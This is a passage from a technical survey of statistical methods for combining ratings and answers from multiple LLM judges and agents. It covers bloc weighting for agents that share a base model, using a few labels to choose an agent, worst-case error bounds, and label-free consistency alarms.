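With few items, much of AGORA's gain comes from correcting for how each judge uses the rating scale, rather than from deciding which judges to trust. Ahn tested this by giving every judge in the fitted model the same sensitivity and keeping only the scale corrections. On 50 summaries, the corrections alone raised the rank correlation from 0.526 to 0.540, and restoring the separate sensitivities raised it to 0.550. On the full set, the separate sensitivities contributed about twice as much as the corrections. Dropping the highest and lowest rating of each summary did almost as well as AGORA on 50 summaries, but it did less well on 50 dialogue responses from Topical-Chat, scoring 0.672 against AGORA's 0.696.

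Ahn chose these five judges to be of uneven quality. With 30 random panels of five, drawn from 14 models, the differences on 50 items were smaller:

| Task | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| Dialogue responses | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Translations | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |

Here the Dawid–Skene model did worse than the plain average on all three tasks, and AGORA did at most slightly better. An analyst with a typical panel and 50 items therefore loses little by averaging the ratings.

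The choice of judges can matter more than how their votes are combined. Gemma 4 31B, a model that Ahn left out of the original five, scored 0.566 by itself on the full set of summaries, higher than every combination of the five.

### Agreement as a sign of reliability

If weighting helps only when judges differ in quality, it would be useful to know in advance whether they do. Ahn proposes a statistic called *agreement dispersion* for this purpose, which requires no human ratings. Let $\bar r_i$ be judge $i$'s average rank correlation with the other judges on the panel. The dispersion is

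$$\delta=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the }\bar r_i}{\text{mean of the }\bar r_i}.$$

The dispersion is zero when every judge agrees equally well with the rest, and it grows when some judges agree with the rest much more than others do. On the summaries, the original five judges have a dispersion of 0.29. The full set of 14 has a dispersion of 0.21, and with that set AGORA scores only slightly higher than the plain average, 0.577 to 0.572.

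In 60 random panels rating 50 items, AGORA's gain over the plain average tended to be larger when the dispersion was higher (rank correlation 0.73 for summaries and 0.61 for dialogue). Ahn also added up to eight fake judges that rated at random, which raised the dispersion to about 1.1. On summaries, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and the Dawid–Skene model fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

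AGORA also tended to assign higher weights to better judges. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between a judge's weight and its agreement with human ratings was 0.65 for summaries, 0.82 for dialogue and 0.66 for translation. So in these panels, judges who agreed more with the others tended to be better.

That need not be true of other panels, because judges can also agree by sharing mistakes. In the earlier four-voter example, voters 2 and 3 are near-copies with 60% accuracy. Their average correlation with the other voters is 0.39, compared with 0.27 for voter 1 and 0.24 for voter 4, who are both much more accurate. The dispersion is 0.22.

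But the same votes are equally consistent with the alternative account, in which voters 2 and 3 are the independent experts and voters 1 and 4 share their mistakes. The dispersion is therefore 0.22 under both accounts, although giving more weight to the voters who agree most is right only under the alternative.

The choice affects many of the answers, because voters 2 and 3 agree with each other and disagree with voters 1 and 4 on 28% of the questions. Weighting by agreement selects the near-copies' answer, which is right on more than 99% of these questions under the alternative account but on 4% under the first. AGORA's sensitivities would probably favor the near-copies as well, because a single shared quality explains more of the agreement if it tracks their votes.

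Ahn tested random and adversarial judges, but not copies of a weak judge. A judge that rates at random agrees with the others only by chance, so it is easy to detect from its low agreement. The two adversarial judges each reversed an existing judge's ratings, so that a 5 became a 1, and such judges also tend to disagree with the rest of the panel. A copy of a weak judge would instead raise both its own average agreement and the original's, and adding more copies would make them all appear more reliable.

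## Agents that share a base model, and what a few labels add

Developers often build several agents on one base model by, for example, giving it different instructions or letting it look things up. These agents form a bloc. To correct for this, Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested shrinking each agent's vote in proportion to the size of its bloc. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the bloc is, and she found no way to learn that from the votes alone.

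### Thirteen agents on five base models

Six of Berti-Equille's 13 agents used Llama 3.2. One answered directly, one retrieved text first, one took the most common of five sampled answers, and the other three each played a different persona (cautious, expert or skeptical). Four agents used Qwen2.5, in two sizes. The remaining three used Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, respectively.

All of them answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. MMLU covers exam subjects, SciQ covers school science, ARC-Challenge tests school-level reasoning, and TruthfulQA offers popular misconceptions as wrong options. The agents had these accuracies:

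| Base model | Agents | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43–49% | 93–97% | 52–58% | 69–74% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 76–83% | 98–99% | 74–81% | 91–92% |
| Mistral | 1 | 63% | 94% | 56% | 76% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1 | 63% | 98% | 50% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 | 1 | 61% | 93% | 44% | 69% |

On MMLU, the largest bloc is the least accurate, which is the situation in which shrinking its votes should help most.

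### Shrinking the votes of a bloc

Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, starts from the one-coin model, in which agent $i$ is right with probability $r_i$. It treats $r_i$ as uncertain and describes it by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ act like counts of right and wrong answers. Each agent also has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If question $t$ has $K$ options and agent $i$ chose $x_{ti}$, the first update gives the probability $q_{tk}$ that option $k$ is correct:

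$$\ln q_{tk}=c_t+\sum_i w_i\times\begin{cases}\mathbb E[\ln r_i] & \text{if } x_{ti}=k,\\[2pt] \mathbb E[\ln(1-r_i)]-\ln(K-1) & \text{if } x_{ti}\ne k.\end{cases}$$

The constant $c_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the averages are over each agent's current Beta distribution. The second update recounts every agent's right and wrong answers, starting from the same $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ for all agents:

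$$\alpha_i=\alpha_0+\sum_t q_{t,x_{ti}},\qquad \beta_i=\beta_0+\sum_t\big(1-q_{t,x_{ti}}\big).$$

These two updates play the roles of the E-step and the M-step. If every weight is 1, BP-TD is a Bayesian version of EM for the one-coin model. (Berti-Equille also damps the changes from round to round and pulls each agent's reliability toward that of agents it agrees with. The second adjustment changed accuracy on MMLU by less than 1.3 points.)

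The first pass is simply a weighted vote. Every agent starts with the same Beta distribution, so the two averages are the same for all of them, and the first update reduces to

$$\ln q_{tk}=c'_t+\kappa\sum_{i:\,x_{ti}=k}w_i,\qquad \kappa=\mathbb E[\ln r]-\mathbb E[\ln(1-r)]+\ln(K-1).$$

If the starting reliability is high enough to make $\kappa$ positive, the option with the largest total weight wins. With equal weights, this rule is the majority vote. The agents' estimated reliabilities can't affect the answers until the second pass.

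Multiplying a log-probability by $w_i$ is the same as raising the probability to the power $w_i$. Six exact copies with a weight of 1/6 each therefore count as much as one agent. In the earlier example, six copies of a program with accuracy 0.6 outweighed a voter with accuracy 0.9 by 2.43 to 2.20. These weights reduce the copies' total to 0.41, so the more accurate voter's answer is chosen.

But agents that share a base model are usually not exact copies. Six equally accurate agents with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of votes, but BP-TD counts them as one vote. Berti-Equille describes the weights as a heuristic correction, because BP-TD has no model of how the agents' errors came to be related.

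### Three ways to find the blocs

The simplest way to set the weights is to group agents by base model and make $w_i$ one divided by the size of agent $i$'s group. Each Llama agent then gets a weight of 1/6, each Qwen agent 1/4, and each of the others 1. This requires knowing every agent's base model.

If the base models are unknown, BP-TD can use how often agents give the same answer. It measures agreement between two agents as the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. An agent whose agreement with $n$ others reaches a threshold $\theta$ gets the weight $1/(1+n)$. A threshold of 0.5 means agreeing on at least 75% of questions. On MMLU, this threshold recovered the five base models exactly. However, the method also lowers the weight of independent agents that agree because they are right.

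Shared mistakes should be better evidence of dependence than agreement alone, an idea that Berti-Equille's earlier work with Dong and Srivastava applied to copying between websites. But finding mistakes requires an estimate of the correct answers, and that estimate comes from the same votes. If a bloc makes up the majority, its answers become the estimate, so its members seem to make no mistakes and keep their full weight. When the bloc is wrong, agents outside it that agree on the correct answer seem to share a mistake.

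Berti-Equille demonstrated the problem by adding artificial agents to the ARC data and having them all give the same wrong answer to each question. Once they formed a majority, the accuracy of majority voting collapsed. When the artificial agents had the same recorded base model, grouping by base model kept BP-TD's accuracy at about 86%, however many she added. When she disguised their origin, grouping by agreement still gave about 72%, but looking for shared errors gave only about 46%.

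### Results on the four benchmarks

Berti-Equille used 160 questions from each benchmark except TruthfulQA, from which she used 100. She split each set into random halves 40 times and scored every method on one half. Methods with a setting to tune could use the labels of the other half, but apart from the last row, nothing in this table used any labels. It gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
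|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4 | 96.9 | 65.0 | 84.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0 | 96.9 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
| ISP | 63.9 | 96.9 | 52.6 | 85.3 |
| OW-I | 58.7 | 96.9 | 55.3 | 85.2 |
| BP-TD, equal weights | 51.3 | 96.9 | 56.6 | 84.9 |
| BP-TD, grouped by agreement | 71.6 | 96.9 | 61.5 | 83.2 |
| BP-TD, grouped by base model | 71.6 | 97.6 | 58.6 | 87.9 |
| Best agent, chosen with labels | 82.3 | 97.6 | 80.1 | 90.5 |

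Among the methods that combine votes, only BP-TD with bloc weights significantly beat the majority vote, and only on MMLU. Nearly every agent was right on SciQ, so there were few errors to correct.

The Dawid–Skene model failed on MMLU as we would expect from the near-copies example. Its answers matched the most common answer of the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. It also tended to rank less accurate agents higher, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between estimated and true accuracy, compared with +0.94 for BP-TD grouped by agreement.

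Re-estimating the agents' reliability made the bloc so dominant. With equal weights, BP-TD's accuracy falls from the majority vote's 62.4% to 51.3% after about 18 rounds, because each round raises the estimated reliability of agents that agree with each other. With bloc weights, the later rounds changed accuracy on MMLU by only 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain over the majority vote came from the first weighted vote. The later rounds also rank the agents, which helps in deciding which ones to keep.

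To check that her implementations worked, Berti-Equille simulated 13 independent agents with accuracies from 30% to 92%. On 160 questions, the Dawid–Skene model scored 99.2%, the majority vote 97.8%, and BP-TD grouped by agreement 98.3%. The Dawid–Skene model is a good choice when its independence assumption holds, and BP-TD loses a little accuracy by discounting agents who agree because they are right. The simulation also left out every other complication of real questions, such as varying difficulty, but the 98.8% match with the Llama agents shows that the bloc was the main problem on MMLU.

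The results for ISP and OW-I are much worse than those reported by Ai and colleagues, who found that OW-I beat the majority vote in 46 of 48 comparisons. All 48 used one model from each of four families, so no family could dominate. OW-I scores each model against ISP's answers, and when nearly half the pool runs on the same weak model, those answers tend to favor that model. Differences in implementation may also contribute, because Ai and colleagues had released no code and Berti-Equille wrote her own versions from their equations.

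Dividing each group's vote in proportion to its members' answers also helped. A simpler method gives the group's whole vote to the answer that most of its members chose. If the Llama agents split four to two, BP-TD gives the two answers 0.67 and 0.33 of a vote, while the simpler method gives them 1 and 0. With the same groups on MMLU, BP-TD scored 71.6% and the simpler method scored 67.2%.

Using labels to choose the agreement threshold raised BP-TD's accuracy on MMLU to 75.1%. The chosen threshold was usually 0.7, at which the most accurate Qwen agent no longer counted as part of its bloc and regained a full vote. Correlation fusion, an older method for combining correlated sources, scored 74.3%, and Berti-Equille doesn't claim that BP-TD beats it.

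On TruthfulQA, no method of combining votes significantly beat the majority vote, not even CARE, which scored highest at 68.3%. The Dawid–Skene model, ISP and OW-I were significantly worse than the majority vote.

On a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions, the gain from grouping by base model shrank to about three points, 70.7% against 67.4% for the majority vote. The smaller set may have exaggerated the benefit, since an accuracy measured on 160 questions has a standard error of about four points. But Berti-Equille also ran the models at reduced numerical precision for the larger set, and the models' accuracies were closer together. The rank correlation was also lower for BP-TD, at 0.68, and still negative for all the classical methods.

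### Weak blocs and strong blocs

Discounting a bloc transfers its influence to everyone else. Under the majority vote, the six Llama agents have 46% of the votes, the four Qwen agents 31%, and the three single agents 23%. Grouping by base model changes these shares to 20%, 20% and 60%. The single agents gain most of the weight, so the effect should depend on whether they are better than the Llama agents. On these four benchmarks, it did:

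| Benchmark | Average accuracy of the Llama agents | Average accuracy of the single agents | Change from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.0% | 62.3% | +9.2 points |
| ARC | 71.7% | 76.9% | +3.2 points |
| SciQ | 95.0% | 95.2% | +0.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 54.5% | 50.0% | −6.4 points |

Four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, so Berti-Equille also formed 713 smaller pools from the same agents for each benchmark. Of these, 378 were random, and in the other 335 she made sure that the Qwen agents were the largest bloc. She then compared BP-TD grouped by base model with the majority vote:

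| | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Random pools, largest bloc not the most accurate | Better in 98% | Better in 87% |
| Random pools, largest bloc the most accurate | Worse in 84% | Worse in 77% |
| Pools built around the Qwen agents | Worse in 87% | Worse in 94% |

On MMLU, the median gain in the first row was 10 points, and the median losses in the other two were 3 and 5. So discounting tends to help when the largest bloc is weaker than the other agents and to hurt when it is the strongest. The pools share agents and questions, so they amount to far fewer than 713 independent tests, but the pattern is consistent on these two benchmarks.

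On TruthfulQA, BP-TD did worse than the majority vote in most pools of both kinds, possibly because of how the pools were sorted. The Qwen agents are more accurate than the Llama agents on this benchmark, but discounting the Llama agents mainly gives more weight to the single agents, which are less accurate on average.

Berti-Equille also added up to ten noisy copies of the best Qwen agent to the full pool, replacing 10% of each copy's answers with random wrong ones. With ten copies, the majority vote on MMLU rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, while BP-TD grouped by base model stayed between 71% and 72%. BP-TD with equal weights, which had done badly against the Llama bloc, reached 82.5%. Grouping protects against a bloc of wrong agents by discounting their votes, but it also discounts the votes of a bloc that is right.

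An analyst without labels therefore needs to know whether the largest bloc is a weak one. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that require no labels. One was how often the largest bloc's most common answer matched the most common answer of the other agents, and the other was how often BP-TD changed the majority vote's answer. Across all four benchmarks, their AUCs for separating the pools that BP-TD helped from those it harmed were 0.53 and 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall level of agreement doesn't help either, since it was nearly the same on MMLU and TruthfulQA. (Ahn's agreement dispersion has a similar limitation.)

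A better statistic may still exist, because real votes may contain information that these two miss. But no statistic computed from the votes alone can work in every case, because in the four-voter example, the account with a weak bloc and the account with a strong one predict exactly the same votes.

The study also tested only agents that ran on small local models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Berti-Equille suggests that larger models may be less redundant, although Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes. The models had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training, and if models of one family memorized the same answers, their errors would be more alike than on new questions. Berti-Equille, the sole author, designed BP-TD and also implemented several of the competing methods. She has released her code and the agents' answers, so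 others can check the comparisons.

### Choosing one agent with twenty labels

Berti-Equille chose the agent that did best on a few labeled questions and used that agent alone. Five labels were enough for the chosen agent to beat BP-TD grouped by base model on MMLU, but ARC took 20. On TruthfulQA, five were enough to beat the majority vote. With 20 labels, the chosen agent was more accurate than every aggregation method she tested on all three benchmarks. On MMLU it averaged 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD. On SciQ the differences were below 1.5 points.

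A few labels are enough because the Qwen agents are much more accurate than the others. On 20 MMLU questions, a Qwen agent should get about 16 right, a single agent about 12, and a Llama agent about nine. Any of the four Qwen agents is a good enough choice, since even the worst is right 75.6% of the time. BP-TD's first pass, by contrast, gives the Qwen agents no more combined weight than the Llama agents.

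Twenty labels would help much less in a pool of similar agents. In Ai and colleagues' panel of four strong models, the best model beat the majority vote by only 0.9 points on UltraFeedback, and OW-L, which uses no labels, did slightly better than that model. Detecting a lead as small as 0.9 points would take thousands of labels.

The benefit of labels also depends on how they are used. Berti-Equille fixed the answers to between 1% and 20% of the questions and let BP-TD infer the rest, which changed accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions by at most 0.1 points. A known answer adds no more to an agent's count of right and wrong answers than a confident guess does, and most of the count still comes from guesses. Tuning the agreement threshold on ten labels gave 66.9% on MMLU, compared with 71.3% for a standard rule that sets the threshold without labels. Tuning did better than the rule only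 with about 40 or more labels.

Using labels to select a few judges can also work better than using them to weight all the judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), 38 judges compared 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. The majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs and the Dawid–Skene model on 70.9%. Weighting all 38 judges by their accuracy, estimated from labels on half the pairs, raised the score to 73.9%. Keeping only the three judges who did best on those labeled pairs raised it to 80.3%. Extra voters can't lower accuracy this much if their errors are independent and their weights are correct, so shared errors are a likely explanation.

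Li nevertheless recommends keeping all the judges when the goal is accurate probabilities, but the evidence for this is hard to accept. After calibration, the full panel's average log loss on JudgeBench was 0.016. Each wrong answer to a two-way question adds at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the total loss, so an average of 0.016 would require an accuracy of at least 97.7%, far above the 73.9% before calibration.

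With more labels, an analyst could try to learn how the judges' votes interact. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares two ways to use labels for a pool of seven judges. One fits simple models, mostly with one weight per judge. The other builds a lookup table with an entry for each pattern of votes, which can represent any dependence between the judges, but many patterns appear rarely or never in the labeled data.

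Zhu and colleagues tested 20 combinations of benchmark and number of labels, from 20 to 800. The simple models had the lower squared error in 16 of them, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On LLMBar, which tests how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions, the errors with 300 labels were 0.186 for the simple models and 0.203 for the table. These label counts exclude another 200 to 600 labels per benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used to choose the judges and the method.

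The lookup table did better when the correct label depended on a pattern across the votes that no single vote revealed. In artificial data with an interaction among six judges, its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew. The real benchmarks showed little sign of interactions strong enough to justify the extra labels.

Choosing which items to label can also make each label more informative. If all the agents agree on a question, its answer can't show which of them is best. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) used agreement and disagreement between models to choose the most informative items. Across 26 tasks, this reduced the labeling needed to find the best model by up to about 70% compared with the previous best method.

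### Guarantees from a few labels and many votes

*Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues, 2021) uses labeled items to estimate each voter's error rate and unlabeled items to estimate how often each pair of voters disagrees. It then uses these estimates to calculate the highest error rate that a majority vote could have, whatever the dependence between the voters.

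Mazzetto and colleagues prove that error rates alone, without disagreement rates, can't guarantee a better result than using the best voter by itself. The other voters might all be noisy copies of the best one and add no information.

The calculation is short for three voters who are each wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of two-way items, with every pair disagreeing on a share $d$. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the shares of items on which exactly one, two or three voters are wrong. Counting the voters' mistakes gives the first equation below. The second counts disagreements, since an item on which one or two voters are wrong produces two disagreeing pairs:

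$$u_1+2u_2+3u_3=3\varepsilon,\qquad 2(u_1+u_2)=3d.$$

The majority is wrong on a share $u_2+u_3$ of the items. Solving the equations for this sum gives

$$u_2+u_3=\varepsilon-\frac d2+\frac23u_2.$$

Only $u_2$ is unknown. Since $u_1$ and $u_3$ can't be negative, $u_2$ can be at most $3d/2$ and at most $3\varepsilon-3d/2$. The worst case is therefore

$$\begin{cases}\varepsilon+d/2 & \text{if } d\le\varepsilon,\\ 3(\varepsilon-d/2) & \text{if } d>\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

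For example, suppose each voter is wrong on 20% of items and every pair disagrees on 32%. The majority is then wrong on between 4% and 12% of items, however the errors are related. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong on 10.4%. If each pair disagreed on only 10% of items, the majority could be wrong on as many as 25%, which is worse than using one voter. The majority is guaranteed to do better than one voter only if each pair disagrees on more than $4\varepsilon/3$ of items, or about 27% in this example.

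When the voters are unequal or there are more of them, a linear program can find the majority's worst-case error over all distributions of right and wrong votes that fit the error and disagreement rates. For the 90%-accurate voter and the two near-copies, that worst-case error is 42.5%, compared with 10% for the good voter alone. An analyst who knows the three accuracies can use this bound to see that a majority vote would be risky.

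Mazzetto and colleagues tested the method on 45 tasks of telling two kinds of animals apart. The voters were programs trained on other animals to detect attributes such as stripes or flippers. On the nine tasks with the weakest voters, the three versions of the method scored 82.0% to 85.5%, compared with 80.0% for a Dawid–Skene model that also used the labels and 55.9% for the majority vote. The average advantage over Dawid–Skene on these tasks was 15 points when results with less labeled data were included. On the nine tasks with the strongest voters, Dawid–Skene did slightly better, scoring 99.0% while the three versions scored 97.5% to 98.8%.

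The guarantee depends on accurate error rates, but with 20 labels, an estimated error rate of 20% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. If the three voters in the example were each wrong on 29% of items rather than 20%, the worst case would rise from 12% to 39%. Bad estimates can also contradict the observed disagreements, leaving the linear program without a solution. Mazzetto and colleagues skip groups of voters for which this happens. Their method handles only two classes. *Adversarial Multi Class Learning under Weak Supervision with Performance Guarantees* (2021) extends the worst-case approach to more classes, also without restricting how the voters depend on each other.

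### Consistency checks without labels

Even without labels, if two judges give different answers to the same question, at least one of them must be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a general test. The user sets a minimum standard, such as being right more than half the time on every label. A program then goes through every possible split of the items among the labels and checks whether all the judges could meet the standard given their votes. It raises an alarm if there is no split under which they all could.

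The test makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are related. If the questions have correct answers, it can't give a false alarm, because it raises an alarm only when no answer key would let every judge meet the standard.

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the test with 25 comparisons of chatbot responses. For each comparison, GPT-4 and a human panel either picked the better response or called a tie. They disagreed on nine comparisons, so they made at least nine mistakes between them. At least one of them therefore made five or more, which means they can't both be more than 80% accurate. According to the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 was right on 14 comparisons and the panel on 15, so the conclusion is correct, but their accuracies were much lower than 80%, at 56% and 60%.

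Corrada-Emmanuel makes the stronger claim that, on the same data, the two judges can't both be right more than half the time on each of the three labels. The published counts contradict this. If the panel's answers were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 wins for the first response, 10 of 18 wins for the second, and all 3 ties, so both judges would be above half on every label. The logic of the test is sound, but an alarm for that standard would be a mistake in applying it.

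An alarm doesn't show which voter is inaccurate. The 90%-accurate voter disagrees with each of the near-copies on 42% of questions, so at least one voter in each of these pairs is wrong on at least 21% of questions. This is true whether the near-copies are weak voters who share mistakes or experts who are right 97% of the time.

The test also misses mistakes that the judges share. The two near-copies disagree on only 5% of questions, so they could pass a standard of 95% accuracy even though each is wrong on 40%. If all the judges on a panel give the same wrong answers, they never disagree, so the test raises no alarm.
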